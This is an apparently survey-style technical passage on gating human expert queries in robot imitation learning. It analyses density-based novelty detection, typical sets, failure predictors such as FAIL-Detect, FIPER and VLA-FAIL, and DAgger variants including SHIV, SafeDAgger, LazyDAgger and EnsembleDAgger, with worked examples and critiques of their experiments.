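Each photograph has 3,072 dimensions, so a gap of 1.07 bits per dimension makes the density of a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. Two other kinds of density model showed the same effect. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes a general tendency of the models to favour unfamiliar data that are "simpler" than the training data.

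For the house numbers, log p(z) was slightly lower than for the photographs, as it should be, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a flow in which the volume term is the same for every image, and it still assigned higher density to the house numbers. They attribute that gap to the means and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's log density. A camera obscured by fog produces a very simple image, so a gate that relied on density might rate fog as more familiar than the track.

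### High density is not the same as typical

Even a perfect density model can accept states that no demonstration would produce. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where all of them are zero. But the squared distance of a random draw from that point averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78, so nearly all draws lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 55. The centre has e¹⁵³⁶ times the density of a typical draw, but no draw comes close to it. The *typical set* is the region where the log density is close to its average, here the shell.

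The theory of level sets still holds. The smallest region with 95% of the probability is a solid ball, because leaving out the interior would barely reduce the volume. But a gate needs to test whether the demonstrations could plausibly have produced the current state, which is different from testing whether the state lies in the level set. With one or two coordinates, the two tests give nearly the same results.

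A gate can test for typicality by flagging densities that are too high as well as too low. This would catch the all-zero image, but it would pass any unfamiliar image whose density is average. Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, recording brightness on a logarithmic scale multiplies the density by a different factor for each image, which can reverse which of two images has the higher density.

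### Detecting failures from novelty

Several recent robot systems use novelty to predict whether a policy is about to fail. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns a score from successful runs only and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold varies with the time elapsed in the run, and the designer calibrates it on further successful runs.

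Their new score, logpZO, uses *flow matching*, which trains a network to predict the direction from a data point to random noise:

1. Pair each observation O with a noise vector Z, and train a network v to predict Z − O from the intermediate point O + s(Z − O), for values of s between 0 and 1.
2. For a new observation, take a single step from s = 0 to estimate the noise: Ẑ = O + v(O, 0).
3. Use the squared length ‖Ẑ‖² as the novelty score.

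Xu and colleagues reason that familiar observations produce typical Gaussian noise, while unfamiliar ones produce longer vectors. Their score omits the volume term, which is hard to compute in high dimensions.

The single step may work for a simpler reason, which is that the score is in effect a reconstruction error, like that of an autoencoder. At s = 0, the network's input contains no information about Z. If the noise is independent of the observation, as in standard flow matching, its average is zero whatever the observation, so the best prediction of Z − O is −O. Ẑ is then close to zero for familiar observations. This would help explain how logpZO can avoid the trouble with simple images, since high density does not improve the score.

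The policies in these experiments plan a *chunk* of several actions at once, carry out the first few and then plan again. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores:

| Score | What it measures | Input |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Length of the estimated noise vector | Observation |
| lopO | Density of the observation under the same flow model | Observation |
| RND | Prediction error against a random target network | Observation and planned actions |
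| CFM | Curvature of the path from observation to noise | Observation |
| NatPN | Uncertainty about which cluster the observation belongs to | Observation |
| DER | Uncertainty in a network that predicts the actions | Observation and planned actions |
| PCA-kmeans | Distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres | Observation |
| STAC | Mismatch between the overlapping parts of successive plans | Planned actions |
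| SPARC | Smoothness of the planned motion | Planned actions |

The four simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame with a hook. The researchers raised the camera by 10 centimetres during the run to create unfamiliar conditions. Two real robot arms folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. In some of those runs, a person pulled the towel away, the towel started crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, or the cleaning towel had a new colour.

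They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that do not, so guessing gives 50%. The best-performing score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a designer would have to choose one score in advance.

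The logpZO score was the most consistent. Across eight simulated settings and two measures of accuracy, it ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons, while RND did so in 10. It was also among the three fastest to raise an alarm in seven of the eight simulated settings. On the real robots, logpZO ranked in the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons and RND in 8. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which has to sample 256 plans at each step.

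Part of this advantage came from the threshold. STAC originally used a constant threshold. On the nut task, its alarms came after 352 steps on average, while successful runs took 151. With a threshold that varied over time, the alarms came after 119 steps, and weighted accuracy, which gives more weight to the rarer outcome, rose from 0.38 to 0.76. The change made STAC less accurate on some other tasks.

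FAIL-Detect measures novelty in a space of image features and robot state, such as joint and gripper positions. This space has 274 to 6,732 dimensions, depending on the task. Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the image. Each score is computed from only the two latest observations, and logpZO does not use the planned actions, so it cannot detect a bad plan in a familiar state until the effects appear in the observations. Some alarms came just as the gripper lost the nut or the hammer fell, which is late for calling an expert.

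### Adding the spread of planned actions

A robot can often cope with an unfamiliar state, so using novelty alone to predict failure causes many false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) therefore combines novelty with a measure of how much the policy's actions vary. Its system, FIPER, measures novelty by applying RND to the policy's own embedding of its observations. It also samples many action chunks for the same observation and measures their *entropy*. For each future time step, it divides the space of possible gripper positions into cells, finds the share pᵢ of samples in each cell i, and computes −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It adds these values over all the steps in the chunk to get the entropy score.

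Entropy suits this purpose better than variance. Suppose that at one step, half of 32 plans are in one cell to the left of an obstacle and half are in one cell to the right. Either route would work, and the entropy is only 1 bit, but the variance is large. If the 32 plans are in 32 different cells, the entropy is 5 bits, even if the cells are close together and the variance is small.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, shaping a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table. Averaged over the five tasks, the results were:

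| Method | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| RND on planned actions | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| RND on embeddings | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Action entropy | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| FIPER | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

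The alarm time is measured as a fraction of the longest allowed run, and only for failures that the method caught. Of the three embedding-based scores, PCA-kmeans is the least accurate. The other two, logpZO and RND, are about equally accurate, but at these thresholds RND catches many more failures and raises many more false alarms. Action entropy alone beats every novelty score on average.

Letting either signal raise an alarm, instead of requiring both, lowered accuracy from 0.78 to 0.53 with the same type of threshold, and only 5% of successful runs finished without an alarm. Even FIPER raised an alarm in about a third of successful runs, which would be a heavy burden on an expert who had to answer each one. These figures may be optimistic because the researchers chose each method's window and threshold type by its results on these same tasks. Each real task also had only 20 test runs.

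Römer and colleagues also tried RND on raw images, where it did much worse. They argue that the policy's encoder filters out visual details that don't matter for its actions. But the encoder learns from the demonstrations which details matter. If every demonstrated block had the same size, the encoder may ignore size, and a larger block could then have an embedding similar to those from the demonstrations.

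Some causes of failure are not visible at first. In the pretzel task, turning the rope about its own axis changed how it bent, but the camera could not show this until the robot had put one end down and the rope sprang back. FIPER needs both signals, so it can also miss a policy that is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar state.

### Novelty inside large pretrained policies

*Vision-language-action models* are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure novelty inside two of them, X-VLA with 0.9 billion parameters and π0.5 with 3.6 billion. They use the features φ just before the network's last layer, after the designer has trained the policy further on demonstrations of the task at hand. The score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*,

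(φ − μ)ᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ (φ − μ),

where μ and S are the mean and covariance of the features over those demonstrations, and λ is a small constant for numerical stability. In effect, this measures how many standard deviations the features are from their mean, taking correlations into account. The method computes a separate distance for each action in the planned chunk and keeps the largest.

Both policies turn random noise into actions, so their features would vary even if the observation stayed the same. VLA-FAIL therefore computes the features from one fixed noise vector. It combines the distance with a second score, which measures how much each new plan departs from the overlapping part of the previous one, relative to the robot's speed. Unlike FIPER, it raises an alarm if *either* score is too high.

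Seligmann and colleagues also applied RND and logpZO to the same features, on six real tasks. They report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and equals the share of failed runs for a useless one, so the two policies' figures are not comparable with each other:

| Score on the same features | X-VLA | π0.5 | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.92 | 0.73 | 153 minutes |
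| logpZO | 0.90 | 0.76 | 183 minutes |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 70 minutes |

The three scores differ little, although RND and logpZO had only one training run on most tasks. Changing the features made a much larger difference. When the noise varied and the features came from all stages of action generation, RND's result on π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49. This suggests that the choice of feature space matters more than the choice of novelty score.

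On a large simulated benchmark, novelty was again not the strongest signal. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for π0.5, while the consistency of successive plans reached 0.96 and 0.75. Combining them gave 0.94 and 0.72, slightly below consistency alone, but detected X-VLA's failures earlier. The whole system added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step, so it can run all the time.

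The Mahalanobis distance treats the familiar region as a single ellipsoid around the mean. If the features form several clusters, the empty space between them can count as familiar. The last layer's features also reflect what the policy is about to do, which may not be what the person asked for. Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops halfway or ignores its instruction, because both its features and its plans may look normal.

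## Combining unfamiliar states with past mistakes: the SHIV algorithm

A novelty score measures only how unfamiliar a state is, so it cannot detect that a policy keeps steering wrongly through a narrow bend it has seen fifty times. The training data can reveal this mistake because they include the expert's action for every state. A program can run the policy on those states and check where the policy's action differs from the expert's.

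The 2016 SHIV algorithm ("Svm-based reduction in Human InterVention") combines this check with a novelty test. Laskey calls a state risky if training states are sparse around it, or if the policy still mispredicts the expert's action in nearby training states. Neither condition measures the chance that the car will leave the track. SHIV follows DAgger's loop but requests labels only for risky states.

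### How SHIV chooses states to label

Let uᵢ be the expert's action in training state xᵢ, and let ℓ(π(xᵢ), uᵢ) measure how much the current policy's action differs from it. SHIV marks each training state:

yᵢ = +1 if ℓ(π(xᵢ), uᵢ) ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise.

If the policy can only go left, straight or right, the loss is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. Setting ε to 0 then makes every wrong action count as a mistake. With continuous actions, the designer has to choose how large an error to tolerate.

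The marks split the training data into *reproduced* states (+1) and *mispredicted* states (−1). SHIV fits a separate one-class SVM to each set, with its own bandwidth and its own ν, the largest share of states that may fall outside the boundary. Write gₛ(x) = +1 if x lies inside the region of reproduced states and −1 if it lies outside, and define gᵣ(x) in the same way for the mispredicted states. SHIV requests a label for x if

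gₛ(x) = −1 or gᵣ(x) = +1.

Laskey describes the second classifier as carving holes in the region that the first one accepts. The whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. The expert gives a few demonstrations.
2. The learner trains a policy on all the labels collected so far.
3. SHIV compares the policy's actions with the expert's on every training state, splits the states into two sets and fits the two classifiers.
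4. The policy runs from start to finish.
5. The expert labels the risky states from that run and no others.
6. The new labels join the training data, and the loop returns to step 2.

The expert never takes control, so nobody has to be available during the run, and the expert's driving does not affect which states the data contain. But a bad early policy can do damage, so SHIV suits simulators and robots whose mistakes do little harm.

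### Two intervals on a line

Suppose the policy reproduces the expert's action in states 0 and 2 but not in states 0.9 and 1.1. The first classifier has a bandwidth of 1 and the second 0.5, and each must keep all of its training states inside. By symmetry, each classifier gives both of its states a weight of 0.5, and its threshold is the score of either state.

| State | First score (threshold 0.568) | Second score (threshold 0.962) | Label requested? |
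|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.604, inside | 0.606, outside | No |
| 0.85 | 0.607, inside | 0.939, outside | No |
| 1 | 0.607, inside | 0.980, inside | Yes |
| 2.5 | 0.463, outside | 0.013, outside | Yes |

The first classifier accepts the interval from 0 to 2, and the second accepts the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. SHIV therefore requests a label for any state outside the first interval or inside the second.

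SHIV treats the state 0.85 as safe, even though it lies only 0.05 from a known mistake and 0.85 from the nearest state that the policy gets right. On a line, the hole always ends at the outermost mistakes. A larger bandwidth doesn't move its edges, because the threshold rises along with the surrounding scores. With only one recorded mistake, the hole is that single point, regardless of the bandwidth or the number of coordinates in a state.

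The second bandwidth does control whether the gaps between mistakes fill in. If the mistakes were at 0.2 and 1.8, a bandwidth of 0.5 would give two holes, each about 0.02 wide, while a bandwidth of 1 would give one hole from 0.2 to 1.8. To extend the hole outwards, a designer would have to lower the second classifier's threshold instead. In the original example, a threshold of 0.8 would widen the hole so that it runs from about 0.67 to about 1.33.

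The second classifier is also useful only where the first one's region covers a gap between the reproduced states. If the first classifier's bandwidth were below about 0.9, state 1 would lie outside its region, and SHIV would request a label there even without a record of mistakes.

### An earlier rule based on novelty and mistakes

SHIV builds on MMD-IL, which Kim and Pineau introduced in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*. Their novelty score is the distance between the mapped state Φ(x) and the average of the mapped training states:

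MMD(x)² = k(x, x) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

With a Gaussian kernel, the first term is always 1, and the last term doesn't depend on x. For a single dataset, thresholding this score is therefore the same as thresholding a kernel density estimate.

MMD-IL asks for the expert's action when the score exceeds a threshold. If the policy's action is close enough to the expert's, the policy continues and the algorithm discards the expert's action. Otherwise, the robot carries out the expert's action and the algorithm stores it. MMD-IL also trains a separate policy on each round's data, and at each step it uses the policy whose data lie closest to the current state.

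In a simulated task of speeding up from 2 to 7 metres per second and holding that speed, MMD-IL came close to the expert's reward after one round, while DAgger had trouble matching that reward. Kim and Pineau give two likely reasons. DAgger's early policies drove at more than 16 metres per second, so much of its data came from speeds that a good driver never reaches. Its single policy may also have been too simple for the whole task.

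MMD-IL never queries the expert in a familiar state, so it would miss the narrow bend that the policy keeps getting wrong. It may also query the same state twice, because it discards the label when the policy acts correctly in a novel state, and the state is still novel on the next visit. SHIV keeps the label, which extends the region of reproduced states. However, MMD-IL offers some protection during training, since the expert's action replaces a bad one before the robot carries it out.

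### Driving and grasping experiments

Laskey tested SHIV in a driving simulator with a top-down view. Each track was a random convex polygon with five to seven sides. The car moved at a constant speed and could go straight or turn 15 degrees left or right. A standard image-processing step turned each picture into 27,926 numbers describing the directions of edges, and the policy was a linear classifier on those numbers.

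The expert was a program that planned only a limited time ahead and left the track 5.4 times per lap on average. It drove two demonstration laps. SHIV then ran for six rounds on each of 40 tracks, with both bandwidths set to 200 and ν set to 0.1 for the reproduced states and 0.001 for the mispredicted ones. SHIV needed 71% fewer labels than DAgger to do about as well as the expert. On the floating kart track, the same reduction would shorten eleven hours of labelling to about three.

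This test was easy in some ways. The expert left the track five times a lap, so the standard to match was low. The track was convex, so all its bends went the same way. The simulator also returned the car to the middle of the track whenever it left, so the policy never had to steer back onto the track.

In the second experiment, a person used a game controller to teach a simulated arm to grasp an object without knocking others off a table. The state consisted of 22 numbers: the positions and angles of six objects, three joint angles and the opening of the gripper. The person gave one demonstration, and the rounds continued until the policy completed a run without dropping an object or missing the grasp. Over eight trials, SHIV needed 64% fewer labels than DAgger. The target's position had a standard deviation of only 3% of the table's width, so the scene was much the same each time.

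The arm's actions were continuous, and Laskey set ε to the median of the policy's errors. Half of those errors are above the median by definition, so "mispredicted" means that an error was larger than usual, not that it mattered for the grasp. If a designer recomputes the median each round, about half of the training states will count as mistakes no matter how accurate the policy becomes.

Laskey also lists a third task, inserting a surgical needle, with data from a real robot. The dissertation gives no separate result for it, only an overall saving of up to 70% for the three tasks.

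### A comparison of five query rules

Laskey also compared SHIV's rule with four others on 50 of the driving tracks:

| Rule | When it marks a state as risky |
|---|---|
| Confidence | The state is close to the policy's boundary between two actions |
| Committee | Three classifiers, each trained on 80% of the data, disagree |
| MMD | The novelty score exceeds a threshold set to mark 10% of states |
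| One-class SVM | The state is outside the region of all the training states |
| SHIV | The state is outside the region of reproduced states or inside the region of mispredicted ones |

After a policy trained on the two demonstration laps drove once, Laskey measured the share of risky states (presumably those where the policy's action was wrong) that each rule had marked as safe. SHIV had the lowest share, about half that of MMD. The one-class SVM alone did worse than SHIV but clearly better than confidence, the committee and MMD.

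Laskey argues that confidence and committees rely on a model fitted to the old distribution of states, which becomes unreliable once the policy reaches new states. The committee in this test was also weak because any two of its members shared at least 60% of the data and so tended to make the same mistakes.

The comparison counts only the risky states each rule missed, so a rule that marked every state as risky would score perfectly. Laskey did not set the five rules to make the same number of requests. SHIV can request labels both outside the reproduced region and in the holes inside it, so part of its lead over the one-class SVM may come from asking more often. A fairer test would compare the rules at an equal number of labels. The test also covers only the first run after the demonstrations, when many states are new and novelty is most informative. The holes should matter more in later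 rounds, when the policy mostly visits familiar states.

### The effect of the bandwidth

Laskey then varied the first classifier's bandwidth, again with six rounds on each of 40 tracks. The cost is the number of times the car left the track:

| Bandwidth σ | Cost after six rounds | States labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 4,122 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 3,864 |
| 150 | 5.9 | 1,859 |
| 200 | 6.1 | 1,524 |
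| 250 | 6.3 | 1,536 |
| 350 | 13.2 | 521 |

With a bandwidth of 1, almost every new state looked unfamiliar, so SHIV behaved much like DAgger. With a bandwidth of 200, the expert labelled 63% fewer states, and the cost rose only from 5.8 to 6.1.

Laskey concludes that SHIV is robust to the choice of bandwidth, because values from 150 to 250 all work about equally well. But a bandwidth of 350, only 40% above the top of that range, more than doubled the cost. At that width, the first classifier accepts almost every state, so the policy gets few new labels and the method becomes plain cloning. The designer may not notice this during training, because few requests for help can mean either that the policy is good or that the accepted region is too large. The only way to tell is to measure the policy's performance separately.

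### Weak points in the design

The reported savings don't count the labels used to choose the bandwidths. Laskey tried a grid of values for both bandwidths, ran SHIV for three rounds with each combination and compared the policies' errors. A grid of four values for each bandwidth takes 16 such runs, all of which need labels. A program can provide these labels using only computing time, but a human expert could easily have to provide more labels for this search than SHIV later saves.

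SHIV also continues to request labels after the policy has learned the task. With ν at 0.1 and plenty of data, about a tenth of the reproduced states lie outside the first region, even though the policy copies their labels correctly. If the policy's runs look like the training data, SHIV will request labels for about a tenth of the states in every run, many of them rare states such as the hairpin.

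*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* avoids this problem with a rule called CRSAIL, which compares the distance from a state to its K-th nearest labelled state with a threshold that stays fixed throughout training. As labelled states accumulate, more of each run falls within the threshold, so requests become rarer. The paper reports that resetting the threshold as the policy improved largely removed this decline in requests. SHIV's fixed ν has a similar effect to resetting the threshold, because it moves the boundary every round to leave out the same share of states.

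CRSAIL uses a simple novelty test and no record of past mistakes, yet on simulated robot tasks it matched or exceeded the expert's reward with up to 96% fewer labels than DAgger. These tasks differ from the ones Laskey used to test SHIV, so the result doesn't show that CRSAIL is better than SHIV.

The computation needed to fit a one-class SVM grows cubically with the number of training states in the worst case, though Laskey notes that growth is closer to quadratic in practice. SHIV has to refit both classifiers every round, even on old data, because retraining may correct the policy's mistakes in some states and introduce new ones in others.

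A more basic limitation is that SHIV can find mistakes only in labeled states. Suppose the policy in the two-interval example is also wrong at 0.5. This state lies inside the first region and outside the second, so the expert never labels it and the mistake never enters the data. To address this, the expert could label a small random sample of the states that SHIV classifies as safe. This would uncover some of these mistakes and provide an estimate of how many risky states the gate misses.

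The record of mistakes can also be empty, because a large neural network can often fit every training label, including wrong ones. SHIV then only tests whether a state is unfamiliar, even though the policy may be wrong between the training states. A designer could get a more accurate record by predicting each action with a policy that was not trained on that state.

### When more labels do not help

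SHIV asks the expert to label states where the policy keeps making mistakes. This is worthwhile only if more labels can correct those mistakes, and they may not if the policy is too simple to copy the expert or the expert is inconsistent.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example in which a simulated point has to move to a target on a plane. In one corner beyond the target, the point becomes four times as heavy and needs different forces. The expert uses one linear rule in that corner and another everywhere else, but the policy has to use a single linear rule throughout.

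Cloning worked because the expert never went to the corner, so the policy needed only the ordinary rule. DAgger's policies did enter the corner, and the expert labelled the states they reached there. The learner then had to compromise between two incompatible rules, and its policy did not converge to the expert's. SHIV would probably have the same trouble, because it would request labels in the corner at first because the states are unfamiliar, and later because the policy still makes mistakes there.

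Laskey and colleagues also prove that DAgger can settle on the worse of two policies even with unlimited data. Suppose a car reaches a fork where the expert says "left". On the left branch, the expert says "left" twice more, and on the right branch, the expert says "right" twice. The policy can only be "always left" or "always right". A car that tries to go left slips onto the right branch a quarter of the time.

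"Always left" makes half a mistake per run on average, and "always right" makes one. But if the only demonstration slips onto the right branch, its labels are left, right, right, and the learner picks "always right" because it fits most of them. Every later run then takes the right branch and produces the same three labels, so the learner never changes its choice. The probability of getting stuck this way is 1 in 4 with one initial demonstration but only 1 in 256 with four.

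In other cases, a simple policy benefits from DAgger's labels. Laskey and colleagues compared DAgger with cloning on 100 random grid worlds in which a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding penalty squares. DAgger did better than cloning with a linear policy, which could not copy the expert, although neither method matched the expert's performance. Both methods reached that performance at the same rate when they used deep decision trees, which could copy the expert.

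The two results are probably opposite because of where the final policy ends up in each case. The linear policy on the grid could not follow the expert's path, so it kept reaching other squares and needed labels for them. The moving point could have done its whole task without entering the heavy corner, so labels from there only made the policy worse. The states worth labelling are therefore those the finished policy will visit, and neither of SHIV's tests measures whether it will visit a given state.

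Similarly, choosing which points to label by a score can increase error when the model cannot represent the true function. Burbidge, Rowland and King (2007), in *Active Learning for Regression Based on Query by Committee*, fitted a quadratic curve to 100 noisy points, chosen either at random or where a committee of five models disagreed most. When the true curve was quadratic, the average squared error was about 0.003 with either method. When they added a small cubic term to the true curve, the error was 0.006 with random points and 0.047 with points chosen by disagreement.

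The committee's points came from a different distribution from the test points. This is harmless if the model can fit the curve everywhere, but otherwise fitting the committee's points makes the model less accurate on the test points. Laskey cites this work as evidence against committees when the distribution shifts, but in Burbidge and colleagues' experiments the result depended on whether the model could fit the target. With more flexible polynomials, the committee did better than random choice. SHIV also fills the training set with unusual states, so using it with a linear policy, as in the driving test, carries a similar risk.

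Labels on the states a more capable policy visits can be very valuable, but their value falls quickly. In the object-pushing study by Boyalakuntla and colleagues, one round of DAgger raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points, to 87.1%. Two more rounds nearly doubled the number of labels, from 57,125 to 111,555, but raised the success rate only to 90.7%. A gate could probably have eliminated many of the later labels with little effect on the success rate.

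An inconsistent expert causes a different problem. Laskey and colleagues made the expert in the grid worlds give a random action 30% of the time. Cloning and DAgger needed more data, but both still reached the expert's normal performance because random errors average out. SHIV's record of mistakes does not average them out. If 30% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect policy fails to match 30% of its training labels. The second classifier has to enclose nearly all of those states, since its ν is only 0.001. With a wide bandwidth, the region it encloses could cover most of the familiar region, and SHIV would request labels almost everywhere.

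Human errors may not average out so well either. Laskey and colleagues asked ten students to teach a real robot arm to push one object away from a group. Each student gave 20 demonstrations by remote control, then gave 40 more or corrected the robot's actions in videos of 40 of its own runs. The policies succeeded about 60% of the time with demonstrations alone and 40% with corrections.

Five of the students then watched their own demonstrations and tried to mark the same actions. Their marks had a correlation with their original actions of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out.

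SHIV also asks people to label actions after the fact, so it reduces the number of corrections but doesn't make each one easier. A designer could watch for states where the policy still predicts the wrong action after several rounds of new labels nearby. In those states, a more flexible policy, or an expert who takes control and demonstrates the recovery, is likely to help more than requesting another label.

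## Disagreement with the expert and disagreement among models

SHIV can detect mistakes only in states that the expert has already labelled. To judge the policy's action in a new state, a gate must compare it with the expert's action or a substitute. Researchers use the words "disagreement", "discrepancy" and "uncertainty" for several such comparisons, which differ in the resources they require and in what they detect.

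### Measured difference, predicted difference and ensemble variance

The *measured difference* is the distance between the policy's action and the expert's action in the same state. Measuring it requires one expert action per state, so a gate that relies on it in every state saves the expert no work. MMD-IL reduces this work by requesting the expert's action only in novel states. The measurement is exact, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters.

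The *predicted difference* comes from a model trained on states where the expert's action is known. The model doesn't need the expert while the policy is running, but the designer has to retrain it whenever the policy changes. It detects states that resemble earlier mistakes.

*Ensemble variance* is the spread of the actions proposed by several policies trained from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. Calculating it doesn't require the expert's action or any extra labels, but training and running K policies takes about K times as much computation as one. It detects states where the training data don't determine which action to take.

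Suppose three policies steer on a scale from −1 to 1, and the spread is the standard deviation of their commands:

| Situation | Three commands | Average | Spread | Expert | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar straight | 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar grass | −0.50, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Familiar narrow bend | 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
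| Obstacle with room on both sides | −0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With a limit of 0.05, a gate based on the measured difference leaves the policy in control on the grass, where the average happens to match the expert. A gate based on spread misses the bend, where all three policies make the same mistake. Both gates call the expert at the obstacle, although any one of the three policies would get past it. (The average of 0.17 might well hit it, so the call is unnecessary only if a single policy drives.)

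*Query by committee* is an old machine learning method of requesting labels where several models disagree. A label can rule out some of the models only if their predictions differ, so labels are less informative in states where all the models agree. This is a reason to expect faster learning from requesting labels where the models disagree. Using disagreement as a warning of danger also requires assuming that models are usually right when they agree.

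### SafeDAgger: predicting large differences

Zhang and Cho, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (2017), add a second network to DAgger, which they call a safety classifier. Their algorithm, SafeDAgger, works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains a policy. The expert also provides a separate set of labelled states for the classifier.
2. A program marks each labelled state as safe if the squared difference between the two steering angles is at most 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho chose this limit so that about 20% of the initial examples would count as unsafe.
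3. The classifier learns to predict this mark from the features in the policy's last convolutional layer.
4. The policy drives while the classifier's output is "safe", and the expert drives otherwise. Only the states marked unsafe join the training data.
5. Both networks retrain, and the loop returns to step 4.

The tests used a racing simulator with seven training tracks and three test tracks, and a rule-based program as the expert. Even a policy trained only by cloning completed its test laps when the classifier could hand control to the expert, which drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without help, and improved faster than a policy trained with DAgger.

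Zhang and Cho also report that DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries as SafeDAgger. This figure overstates SafeDAgger's advantage because, in the DAgger condition, the expert labelled up to 390,000 frames per round and the learner then kept a random 10,000 to 30,000 of them. Choosing those frames before labelling them would have removed the difference in queries. The more useful result is that, with equal amounts of training data, the policy learned faster from the states SafeDAgger selected than from random ones.

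The word "safety" is also too strong, since the classifier predicts a difference in steering rather than a crash. It shares a weakness with SHIV, because the expert never labels a state that the classifier wrongly marks as safe.

### LazyDAgger: different rules for taking and returning control

SafeDAgger uses the same classifier to call the expert and to end the takeover. When the classifier's output hovers around the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps, which is too fast for a person who needs six seconds to take over.

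LazyDAgger still uses the classifier to decide when to call the expert, but not when to return control to the policy. While the expert drives, the program receives the expert's action at every step, so it can compare that action with the policy's without further queries. The policy regains control only when the difference falls below a second threshold, which is lower than the one used to define an unsafe state. The gap between the thresholds prevents control from switching back and forth too often. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions before the robot carries them out, so that each takeover covers a wider range of states, but it stores the original actions as labels.

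On three simulated walking and running tasks, Hoque and colleagues found that LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer context switches than SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger's takeovers are longer, however, so on two of the tasks its total burden was lower only if each switch took more than 4.3 steps on one and 7.6 on the other.

They then tested the switching rules on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn any further during the test. Over ten trials with each method, the results were:

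| Method | Successes | Context switches | Human actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

The switch counts here include switches to the expert and back. If each switch takes as long as L actions, the burden is 53L + 34 for SafeDAgger and 21L + 43 for LazyDAgger, so LazyDAgger's is lower when L exceeds 0.28, as it does for practically any human handover.

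Most of SafeDAgger's failures came from takeovers that ended too early. But three of its eight failures, and both of LazyDAgger's, happened because the classifier failed to call the person even though the actual difference was large. A better rule for returning control can't prevent these missed calls.

### EnsembleDAgger: two tests

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, combine the measured difference with ensemble variance. The policy's action is the average ā of the ensemble's proposals, and the policy may act only if

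‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where a* is the expert's action and σ² is the variance of the proposals. They call these conditions the discrepancy rule and the doubt rule. In the example above, the doubt rule would catch the grass and the discrepancy rule would catch the bend.

The method is meant to protect the robot during training, and it does not reduce the number of actions the expert must supply. If the variance is too high, the expert has to act, and if it is low, the method still needs the expert's action for the comparison. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out, the expert therefore supplies an action at every step. This is practical when the expert is a program.

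Menda and colleagues used an ensemble of ten networks to compare the two rules on a simulated pendulum, whose state has only two coordinates. They set the thresholds so that both rules let the policy act in equally large parts of the state space. The doubt rule let it act near the labelled states. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered regions far from the data, some of them dangerous, where the policy and the expert agreed by chance.

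Each setting was run 100 times on a simulated running robot. For the same loss of reward during training, the doubt rule produced a better policy than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules made training safer still and slightly improved the policy at one of the five settings tested.

These results depend on the assumption that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones. Menda and colleagues expect this to hold if the expert keeps a margin from danger, but they mention that in some tasks the expert has to pass close to a hazard to reach the goal. Doubt would be low on a cliff road, for example, because the expert drove it often, even though the road is dangerous.

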